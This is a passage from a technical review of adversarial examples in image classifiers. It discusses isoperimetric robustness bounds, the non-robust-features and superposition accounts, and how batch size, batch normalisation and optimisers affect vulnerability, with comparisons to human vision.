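At σ = 0.1, a classifier would have to make fewer than about one error in $10^{88}$ noisy images for the median distance to exceed 2, the usual L2 perturbation limit for ImageNet. Networks make far more errors than that. Ford and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images but only 77.5% on new images with the same noise.

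Noise as short as an adversarial perturbation is still almost harmless, because the bound relates short perturbations to noise at least a hundred times longer.

### Noisy images and clean ones

The bound applies to noisy images but not to the clean photograph. Suppose a classifier is right about everything within 389.6σ of $x_0$ and wrong about everything beyond. About 1% of the noisy images fall outside this ball, and because the noise has nearly the same length every time, a typical noisy image is only 1.6σ inside the surface. The clean image is at the centre, about 390σ from the nearest error. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the same objection to concentration arguments in general, which is that they fail if natural images lie deep inside the region that the classifier assigns to their class.

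For a linear classifier, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is exactly $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. Ford and colleagues checked whether deep networks behave similarly. For each test image from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance PGD found was close to the linear prediction. In one example, noise of σ = 0.08 made an ImageNet network label a panda as a miniature poodle once in a thousand tries. The linear formula puts the nearest "poodle" at an L2 distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. PGD also found an image at 0.024 that the network assigned to a different wrong class.

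However, a system can be robust around clean images while still making many errors in noise, and a brain might be such a system. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially resisted small L-infinity perturbations well, but it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly in noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for a normally trained network.

Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and used PGD to search for the error nearest to each copy. Unless PGD missed much closer errors, five networks were about as robust on these noisy images as any classifier with the same error rates could be. A brain could be much more robust on them only by making fewer errors in noise.

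### Inevitability theorems

Other theorems try to cover natural images directly. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat an image with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1 as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. They consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let $U$ be the highest density of the class's images anywhere in the cube, on a scale where images spread evenly over the cube have density 1. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

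$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

This version includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. This version applies even to a perfect classifier, because Shafahi and colleagues count any change of label as adversarial, even if the image becomes a real member of another class.

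The guarantee depends heavily on $U$. If the class fills the cube evenly, $U$ is 1, and with ε = 2 the probability is at least 99.99997%. If each of the 150,528 values instead covers only 99.99% of its range, the class occupies a box with a volume of $0.9999^{150528}$, so $U$ is about 3.4 million. The guaranteed probability then falls to 4%, and it reaches zero if the range is slightly smaller still.

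Real images are much more tightly packed than this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew the smallest box around each class in three image collections, aligned with the main directions in which the images vary. They wrote its volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For vegetable seeds at 96 × 96 pixels, λ averaged 2.91, as if the box covered about 5% of the range in every direction. The theorem gives a useful guarantee only if π times the mean squared change per pixel value is larger than λ. For typical attacks that product is at most about 0.0003, while λ was at least 0.66 for every class.

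These volumes are probably too small, because most of the images were altered copies of a few hundred originals per class, and new photographs could fall outside the boxes. But the gap is so wide that better sampling is unlikely to close it.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the images of at least one class are packed into an exponentially small volume. Two classes could share the same small region, so packing alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists. If the regions are also well separated, one does exist, though we may not know how to train it. Pal and colleagues cite human vision as a robust classifier and infer that natural images must be packed in this way. Their argument can't show that people are robust, because it assumes that they are.

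Measurements also suggest that geometry isn't what limits today's networks. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a theorem that applies to every classifier with a given error rate. Under this theorem, the fraction of inputs within ε of an error is at least as large as it would be for the slowest-growing error set of that size. The paper estimated this minimum for image benchmarks including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in most settings the best robust networks had a far larger fraction of inputs within ε of an error. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) takes this as evidence that concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability of existing networks. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) cautions that the original estimates came from a heuristic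 search and might not be close to the true limits, and offers a more accurate method.

To separate the effects of geometry from those of training, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the fundamental limit on robustness unchanged, except that all L2 distances increase proportionally. Yet normally trained networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. They attributed this to weak training.

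Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues saw a similar pattern in photographs. The classes became more tightly packed as resolution rose, which should leave more room for robust classifiers, but the networks became easier to fool. The mean squared change needed to fool one adversarially trained network on 90% of seed images was 30 times smaller at 400 × 400 pixels than at 64 × 64. These results fit the view that training leaves networks less robust than they could be, at least on photographs without added noise.

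### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect robustness to a network's size. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest amount by which the output can change per unit of L2 change in the input. Suppose a function with $p$ adjustable parameters fits $m$ training examples, each with $n$ values. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

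$$\sqrt{\frac{mn}{p}}$$

With as many parameters as examples, the constant is at least about $\sqrt n$. A smooth fit, with a constant that doesn't grow with $n$, needs about $mn$ parameters.

The law has four main assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from a distribution that satisfies an isoperimetric inequality, or from a mixture of such distributions.
- The labels contain some randomness, and the function fits them more closely than this randomness should allow, so it has partly memorised noise.
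- The parameters have bounded size.
- A small change in the parameters changes the output only slightly.

The proof starts with one fixed, smooth function. Isoperimetry makes its output nearly constant across almost all inputs, so it is very unlikely to match many random labels. If its Lipschitz constant is $L$, the chance that it fits all $m$ labels is at most about $e^{-mn/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so if $p$ is much smaller than $mn/L^2$, probably none of them fits the labels.

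The result holds for every function in the family at once, regardless of how the learner found it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version of the result without the isoperimetric condition. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers, among other cases, Markovian data, where each example depends on the one before. An animal's successive glimpses of a scene are more like Markovian data than independent draws.

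Bubeck and Sellke estimated, in a calculation they call highly speculative, that a good robust network for ImageNet needs $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, well above the $10^8$ to $10^9$ of robust networks at the time. They multiplied 14 million images by an "effective dimension" about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values, because photographs vary in fewer ways than their pixels allow. They also mention another study's estimate of about 40 for this dimension, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, fewer than the billion in Wang and colleagues' robust network. Because the estimates differ so much, the law can't yet show whether current networks are too small.

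The law of robustness gives even less reason to expect brains to be fragile. A human brain has on the order of $10^{14}$ connections, though having enough parameters only makes a smooth solution possible and doesn't ensure that learning finds it. The law doesn't apply to a learner that never memorises noisy labels, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that engineers can avoid its conclusion by stopping training before the network fits the noise.

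### From the theorems to brains

Natural images don't fill the space evenly, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is a weak basis for claims about brains. They suggest spreading out a tightly packed class by adding a little random noise to every pixel value. But noise of up to 8/255 in either direction covers only 6% of each value's range, so the class still occupies a minute part of the cube. The bound of Ford and colleagues gives defenders a better answer. It assumes nothing about natural images, because the experimenter adds the Gaussian noise, but its conclusion is about noisy images.

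Pixel distance may also be the wrong measure for an eye. With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, the limit is an L2 distance of 0.23. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, that distance changes each value by 0.0006, about a seventh of a brightness step, which an ordinary image file would round away. A defender of the view can reply that the perturbation could be concentrated in fewer pixels, and that the inequality covers the whole chain from picture to answer, including any blurring in the eye.

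The theorem that Mahloujifar and colleagues use also allows other measures of distance, and Bubeck and Sellke's proof doesn't require the L2 norm. But in both cases, someone would first have to show that images are concentrated under a measure of distance that matches visual perception.

Applying the bound also requires a measured error rate, not just the general observation that people make mistakes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, note that if Ford and colleagues are right, human mistakes may make human adversarial examples inevitable. They also report that some networks now handle certain kinds of noise better than people do, so people clearly make errors when the noise is heavy enough.

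Defenders can say that the exact error rate hardly matters, since even a ten-thousandfold reduction only doubles the distance. But the distance is directly proportional to the noise level. If people need four times as much noise as a network before they make errors 1% of the time, their limit is four times as far away. At σ = 0.8 it would be 1.86, close to the whole ImageNet budget.

The bound applies only to images that a person would misjudge consistently, for example on more than half of repeated viewings. Someone who presses the wrong key at random once in a hundred trials has a 1% error rate but no fixed set of images that she gets wrong. An experimenter would therefore have to show the same noisy images several times to tell the two kinds of error apart.

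Finally, a nearby error may exist but be impossible to find. If the errors fill a half-space containing 1% of inputs, that half-space is 2.33σ away in one direction, but a random step of that length typically moves only 0.006σ towards or away from it. Without gradients to follow, an experimenter may need far more trials than an animal can perform. Defenders of the view can fairly reply that they claim only that such errors exist. Shafahi and colleagues also accept that attacks could be too hard to compute in practice even where adversarial examples exist.

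The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that people have errors close to noisy images, if they make consistent errors in such noise. It doesn't imply that people and networks share those errors, as Veerabadran and colleagues also point out, because the bound depends on the size of an error set, not its location. For example, if two linear classifiers each get 1% of the noisy images wrong and their boundaries are at right angles, the shortest step that fools one brings the image no closer to the other's boundary.

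## The view that networks and people respond to the same faint patterns

The isoperimetric bounds limit how far away the nearest error can be, but they don't describe what a perturbation contains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that it often contains patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label, in new photographs as well as in the training set. In the paper's account, photographs are full of these patterns, networks learn to use them, and attackers alter them to indicate a different label. If the patterns are in the photographs, a brain that learns from similar scenes might respond to them too.

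### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

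A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. They analysed the idea for two classes whose measurements follow normal distributions. As a small example, suppose each image yields only two independent measurements, one easily visible and one faint:

| | Visible measurement | Faint measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Averages in the two classes | +1 and −1 | +0.05 and −0.05 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.01 |
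| Accuracy when used alone | 84% | 99.99997% |
| Correlation with the label | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Same quantity after the worst change of 0.1 | 0.64 | −0.98 |

The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its class average divided by its variance. Here the weights are 1 for the visible measurement and 500 for the faint one, so the faint measurement determines almost every answer, and an L2 change of about 0.052 reverses the answer on a typical example. A classifier that used only the visible measurement would withstand changes of up to 1 on such an example, but it would get 16% of the images wrong. Standard training optimises only for accuracy, so it favours the faint measurement.

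### Filtering the training images

Nobody can list the measurements in a real photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to filter them. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, and recorded the activity in its last layer before the output for each training image. They then took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until the network produced nearly the same activity as for the original. They gave the result the original's label. The new image should keep the patterns that the robust network uses, while any other patterns come from the random starting image and are unrelated to the label.

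They trained a new network normally on the filtered images and tested it on ordinary photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network as the filter.

| Training method and images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Normal training, filtered by a normal network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
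| Normal training, filtered by a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, and running PGD for up to 2,500 steps barely lowered the 48.2% figure. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, concluded that no single part of the training procedure, such as stochastic gradient descent, is solely responsible for adversarial examples. This is compatible with the theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues, which hold for particular kinds of data.

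But the new network's robustness ultimately comes from the adversarial training that produced the filter. That robustness may also be narrower than the table suggests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on such images had only limited robustness under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget.

### Training on labels that look wrong

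Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set in which the perturbations were almost the only useful guide to the label. For each image, they chose a target class and used PGD to perturb the image until a normally trained network assigned it to that class. They then replaced the correct label with the target. They chose the targets at random in one version and always used the next class in the list in the other, so that every deer was labelled "dog". The perturbations were too small for people to see, so the images looked mislabelled.

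They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Besides CIFAR-10, they used Restricted ImageNet, which sorts animal photographs into nine broad groups. The L2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
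| Random targets, perturbed images | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list, perturbed images | 43.7% | 64.4% |

After training on next-class labels, the new network got 43.7% of ordinary photographs right, while guessing would score about 10%. If the perturbations were noise that happened to exploit quirks of the first network, the new network could learn to connect those quirks with the labels, but this wouldn't help it with ordinary photographs. It should then score near chance after training on random targets, and even worse after training on next-class labels, because the visible content of those images trained it to call deer "dogs" and to call dogs something else. Whatever it learned about real dogs must have come from the faint patterns that PGD had added to pictures of deer.

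The amount of useful pattern in a perturbation depends on the attack. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) repeated the experiment and reached 74.5% accuracy with ordinary perturbations, but only 23.2% with universal perturbations, each of which fools a network on many different images.

### Leaks, copies and bugs

Robust features explain part of the result for random targets. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels remove its correlation with the label, but a perturbation can then shift it by 0.1 towards the new label, creating a weak correlation that a network can learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on ten robust features alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-target images, but only 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the next-class images.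 The next-class result is therefore the better evidence for non-robust features.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) objected that the new network might be copying the old one. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it classified 63.1% of test images correctly, and used it to relabel the training set. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabeled, without perturbing them. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels still classified 49.7% of test images correctly. The wrong labels evidently carried information about what the first network had learned. For example, a network that takes green backgrounds as a sign of frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network can learn the same rule from that mistake.

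Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying supports their account, because a copied feature can help on new photographs only if it was already useful. Wallace's experiment shows that one network can pass useful features to another without perturbations, but it doesn't explain how the perturbations in the next-class images could pass them on if they were noise.

Nakkiran (2019) describes a more serious limit on the account in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He changed PGD so that each step moved an image towards the wrong class for one CIFAR-10 network while keeping ten other networks correct. With an L2 budget of 2.5, these perturbations fooled the target network 99.3% of the time but carried over to a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary PGD. He then gave each perturbed image the label of the class after its own and trained a network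 on the results. That network got 2.8% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 33.2% when the training images were made with ordinary PGD. It gave 70.8% of the photographs the label of the next class, as expected if the perturbations were noise.

Nakkiran also trained a vulnerable network on data with no faint patterns to exploit. Each image was entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and he flipped 10% of the labels. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 changed its answer on nearly every test image. This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law, which links fragility to fitting noisy labels.

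Networks therefore have some adversarial examples that come from bugs and others that come from useful patterns. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and claim only that removing the bugs would leave the second kind.

### Why perturbations transfer

If two networks learn from the same kind of photographs, they probably learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on next-class images perturbed against a ResNet-50 network, then measuring their accuracy on ordinary photographs. The architectures with the highest accuracy were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they don't transfer to other networks and training on them doesn't help a network classify ordinary photographs.

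This fits the cluster theorems, which also attribute the transfer of adversarial examples to shared data. In those theorems, the class averages that ReLU networks learn are non-robust features, and the separate cluster centres are robust ones.

But shared non-robust features can't be the whole explanation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that plain PGD perturbations transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers but better between adversarially trained ones, which should rely less on non-robust features. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes strong transfer from robust networks to their shared reliance on meaningful parts of objects. Perturbing those parts affects many other networks.

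Transfer between two systems may depend more on their using the same features than on those features being non-robust. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attacked the internal representations of image classifiers. These attacks worked as well as ordinary attacks on the pixels but didn't transfer, presumably because each network arranges its representations differently.

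### Dominant and subordinate signals

Veerabadran and colleagues extend the idea to people. They describe a perturbed image as containing a predominant signal, which belongs to the original class, and a subordinate signal, which the perturbation adds. People classify the image by the predominant signal under ordinary viewing conditions, while networks classify it by the subordinate one. People and networks may still be sensitive to both signals and differ only in how much weight they give each.

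A faint signal can influence someone without changing the name she gives to a picture. Suppose a photograph of a dog provides 10 units of evidence for "dog", and a perturbation adds half a unit for "cat". If she has to name the animal, she will say "dog" every time. But if she has to choose the more cat-like of two versions of the photograph, perturbed towards different classes, both contain the same 10 units of evidence for "dog". Only the faint signals differ, and they may influence a choice that would otherwise be a guess.

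If this account is right, people should be slightly biased toward the machine's answer, even though they still name the original object correctly. Veerabadran and colleagues report such a bias. At an L-infinity budget of 2/255, people chose the predicted image 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute the bias to complex statistical regularities in natural images that both people and networks pick up.

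Nakkiran's results also imply that if people respond to patterns that really predict the class, ordinary perturbations should bias them, but perturbations that work on only one network shouldn't. An equal bias from both would suggest that people were reacting to something else, such as visible distortion.

### Too many features in too little space

A rival account locates the problem in how networks store features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with $d$ units has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, so any further features must overlap with others. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length 1, then reading out feature $j$ gives

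$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually does little harm, because only a few features are active in any one image. Suppose 400 units store 1,001 features, and the target feature's overlap with each of the others is either 0.05 or −0.05. If ten others are fully active, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.05 × √10, or 0.16. An attacker who adds 0.02 to the strength of each of the other 1,000, with the right signs, shifts the reading by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1, as much as if the target feature were fully active.

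FGSM works by adding up tiny changes in the same way. But the added features can influence the answer merely because the network stores them in overlapping directions, even if they aren't evidence for the wrong class in any ordinary image. *Toy Models of Superposition* found that vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, but was cautious about extending the idea to real networks.

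Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. In the other direction, adversarial training reduced superposition.

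Nobody can measure superposition directly in a large network, so Gorton and Lewis assessed it indirectly in ImageNet classifiers by training sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately in the more robust networks, which suggests that those networks had less superposition. PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last stage of the network. However, a robust network might also be easier to reconstruct because it discards fine detail. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

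Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input in their artificial task contained evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the largest total. They could therefore check whether a perturbation had changed the correct answer or only the network's answer. When the network had fewer dimensions than classes, PGD found perturbations that closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When it had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

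Superposition can also explain transfer. Networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently when the inputs varied independently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but did not test, that overlapping features could also explain the mislabelled-image results, because the perturbations contain mixtures of features that are useful elsewhere.

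The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the overlaps between classes in the final layer predicted a perturbation's side effects on the other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when they compressed the ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. Some attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions. Overlaps in earlier layers might explain those attacks, but the main experiments didn't cover them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

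### What each account would mean for a brain

Ilyas and colleagues studied only networks, as did the superposition papers, so applying their results to brains is an inference. If natural scenes contain faint but useful patterns, any learner that benefits from accuracy has a reason to use them, whether it learns from batches or from one example at a time. An animal's learning rule might then matter less than what its eyes can detect and what it needs to learn. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these patterns because their vision isn't acute enough, or because they can't grasp fine detail spread across a whole image. Some of the patterns might also come from cameras and image files, and animals would never have encountered those.

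The non-robust features a system learns may also depend on whether it learns from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues trained new networks by several methods on CIFAR-10 images filtered by a normally trained network, which preserve that network's non-robust features. With contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to respond similarly to altered versions of the same image, accuracy was only 43% of its level with natural images, compared with 79% for images filtered by a robust network. Perturbations also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. An animal that learns mostly without labels might therefore share few non-robust features with a standard classifier. It could still have different ones, since the networks trained without labels were also largely non-robust under AutoAttack.

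Superposition would make a brain vulnerable if it stored more features than its neurons could keep apart, however it learned. The harmful perturbations would depend on how that brain arranged its features. If experience had led it to arrange them very differently from a network, the network's perturbations might hardly affect it, as in the experiment where only 5% of attacks transferred. Finding no human bias would count against the idea of shared patterns but would be little evidence for or against superposition. Finding a bias in the machine's direction wouldn't settle which explanation is right either, because people and networks could also have come to arrange their features similarly by learning from similar scenes.

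## Does vulnerability depend on batches, optimisers or training at all?

If networks are vulnerable because of how engineers train them, then changing the training should change the vulnerability. Experimenters can test this in artificial networks by varying one part of the training at a time. They can also test models that learned without batches, and untrained networks.

### Batch size

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, trained a small CIFAR-10 network with batch sizes from 16 to 2,048, each time until it fitted the training set almost perfectly. They then attacked each trained network using FGSM with L-infinity limits of 0.01 and 0.02, which are about 2.5 and 5 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

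| Batch size | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under FGSM, ε = 0.01 | Under FGSM, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.7% | 42.7% | 30.4% |
| 64 | 77.3% | 44.8% | 32.6% |
| 256 | 78.5% | 34.9% | 20.0% |
| 1,024 | 78.5% | 21.6% | 8.4% |
| 2,048 | 77.3% | 16.3% | 3.8% |

Large batches clearly did worse. An MNIST network showed the same trend, with accuracy at ε = 0.2 falling from 53% to 19% as the batch size grew from 64 to 2,048. But the trend stops at the small batch sizes, which matter most for a comparison with online learning. The network trained on batches of 16 was slightly less robust than the one trained on batches of 64, so the table gives no reason to expect a large gain from reducing the batch size to one.

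FGSM is also a weak attack by today's standards. Yao and colleagues saw no difference in these tests when they used ten steps instead of one, but on another CIFAR-10 network in the same paper, ten steps cut accuracy from 15.3% to 4.5%. AutoAttack would probably lower every figure in the table and might shrink the differences between them.

A second problem is the step size. Yao and colleagues trained all the networks under the same conditions, apparently without taking larger steps for larger batches. A pass through 50,000 images gives 3,125 updates with batches of 16 but only about 24 with batches of 2,048, so the large-batch network moves much less per pass. To see how the two quantities trade off, suppose a trainer takes $k$ steps of size η with successive batches $B_1,\dots,B_k$ of $b$ examples each. If the steps are small enough that the gradients hardly change along the way, the total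 movement of the weights is

$$-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i\in B_j}\nabla_\theta J(\theta_j,x_i,y_i)\;\approx\;-\frac{k\eta}{kb}\sum_{i\in B_1\cup\dots\cup B_k}\nabla_\theta J(\theta_1,x_i,y_i)$$

The right-hand side is a single step with a batch $k$ times as large and a step size $k$ times as large. The training path therefore depends mostly on the ratio of step size to batch size. The approximation also holds for $b=1$, so an online learner that takes shuffled examples one at a time with step size η/256 follows nearly the same path as a minibatch learner with batches of 256 and step size η, and should end up about as vulnerable.

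Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, varied the batch size while holding this ratio constant and found that robustness stayed almost the same. Their 2020 follow-up found the same. *Enhance Diffusion to Improve Robust Generalization* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for adversarial training, with a theorem in which batch size affects robustness only through this ratio. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), increasing the batch from 128 to 512 examples, with a larger step size for the larger batch, raised accuracy under attack by 0.88 percentage points.

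The effect of batch size can depend on the kind of attack. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them against two attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The transfer attack was computed on ten other networks. The query attack used no gradients and searched by trial and error, with at most 500 queries to the target. Raising the batch size to 2,048 at a fixed step size improved accuracy under the transfer attack. Under the query attack, accuracy stayed about the same for networks trained on the full data set and fell for groups of networks trained on separate shares of the data.

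The step size had a clearer effect. A single network trained with a step size of 0.0001 scored 48% under transfer and 13% under queries. With a step size of 0.1 it scored 0% and 26%. Zimmer and Karame's explanation is that smaller steps make the loss less smooth, so it changes more abruptly from one input to the next. Perturbations from other networks are then less likely to work, but a direct search finds effective ones more easily. Testing only with transferred perturbations would therefore have made the network trained with smaller steps look more robust, even though it did worse under queries. Tests on brains rely mainly on transferred perturbations, so they could mislead in the same way.

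### Reweighting the examples in a batch

BANG enlarges the weak gradients of examples a network already classifies correctly. It still uses batches but changes how much each example counts. Rozsa and colleagues tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, FGSM steps of any length fooled two normally trained networks on 96.5% and 96.7% of the images they had classified correctly, compared with 34% to 46% for six BANG networks.

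Most of the failed FGSM attacks on BANG networks failed because the gradient was exactly zero. The successful ones needed average changes of only 1.9 to 4.1 brightness steps, no more than for the normal networks, although the images that still had gradients may have been the ones closest to the decision boundary. The apparent robustness of BANG networks is, at least in large part, gradient masking.

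The attack without gradients gives better evidence of a real gain. It fooled the BANG networks on 96% to 98% of the images, but the largest change to any pixel averaged 48 to 77 brightness steps, compared with 18 and 22 for the normal networks. BANG training also made networks somewhat steadier under random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 40 brightness steps changed 39.1% of one BANG network's answers and 46.0% of a normal network's.

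But this attack tries only one direction for each image, and Rozsa and colleagues didn't use PGD, so their results don't show how close the nearest errors were. The method also barely helped networks that had already finished normal training. At best, the experiment supports the idea that the balance between examples matters, but it doesn't show that learning from one example at a time would restore that balance.

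### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is easy to confuse with batch training, but it is a separate component that engineers can add to a network or leave out. During training, it rescales each neuron's input $h_i$ for example $i$ using the mean μ and variance σ² of that input over the minibatch:

$$\tilde h_i=\gamma\,\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta$$

The network learns γ and β, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An example's internal representation therefore depends on the other examples in its batch.

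In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues trained networks with and without batch normalization on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They also compared ready-made ImageNet networks, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the five highest scores. They used a 20-step PGD attack.

| Data and network | Unaltered images, without / with batch norm | Under L-infinity PGD, without / with batch norm |
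|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | 92.6% / 94.5% | 27.1% / 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9% / 88.7% | 52.9% / 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.6% / 95.9% | 20.3% / 14.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 90.4% / 91.5% | 32.8% / 22.0% |

Batch normalisation made every network a little more accurate and much easier to fool. Galloway and colleagues argue that the rescaling discards differences in mean and spread that would help a network distinguish clear examples from ambiguous ones.

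PGD is a reasonably strong attack, but the perturbations were small, at most 0.03 for SVHN and CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet after rescaling the pixels to have a variance of 1. Since pixel values in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of their range, these limits are about 2/255 and 0.6/255 on the usual scale. The networks without batch normalisation were less vulnerable, but not robust.

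Galloway and colleagues also varied the batch size for fully connected MNIST networks of different depths, raising the step size in proportion. Robustness fell as the batch grew in networks with batch normalisation and up to about 25 layers, but not in networks without batch normalisation. This helps to explain the results of Yao and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 networks in the batch-size tests used batch normalisation. Their MNIST network didn't use it and still lost robustness with larger batches, but the fixed step size could be responsible.

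### Optimisers

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the whole gradient by one step size. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as weights with large ones. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared the three on seven data sets. The networks were about equally accurate on unaltered images, but those trained with SGD were always the most robust. A summary of the work, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2024), in *Is Your Neural Network at Risk?*, gives accuracy averaged over Gaussian noise, L2 attacks and L-infinity attacks:

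| Data set | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.0% | 65.6% | 63.5% |
| SVHN | 69.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.2% | 57.7% | 56.5% |
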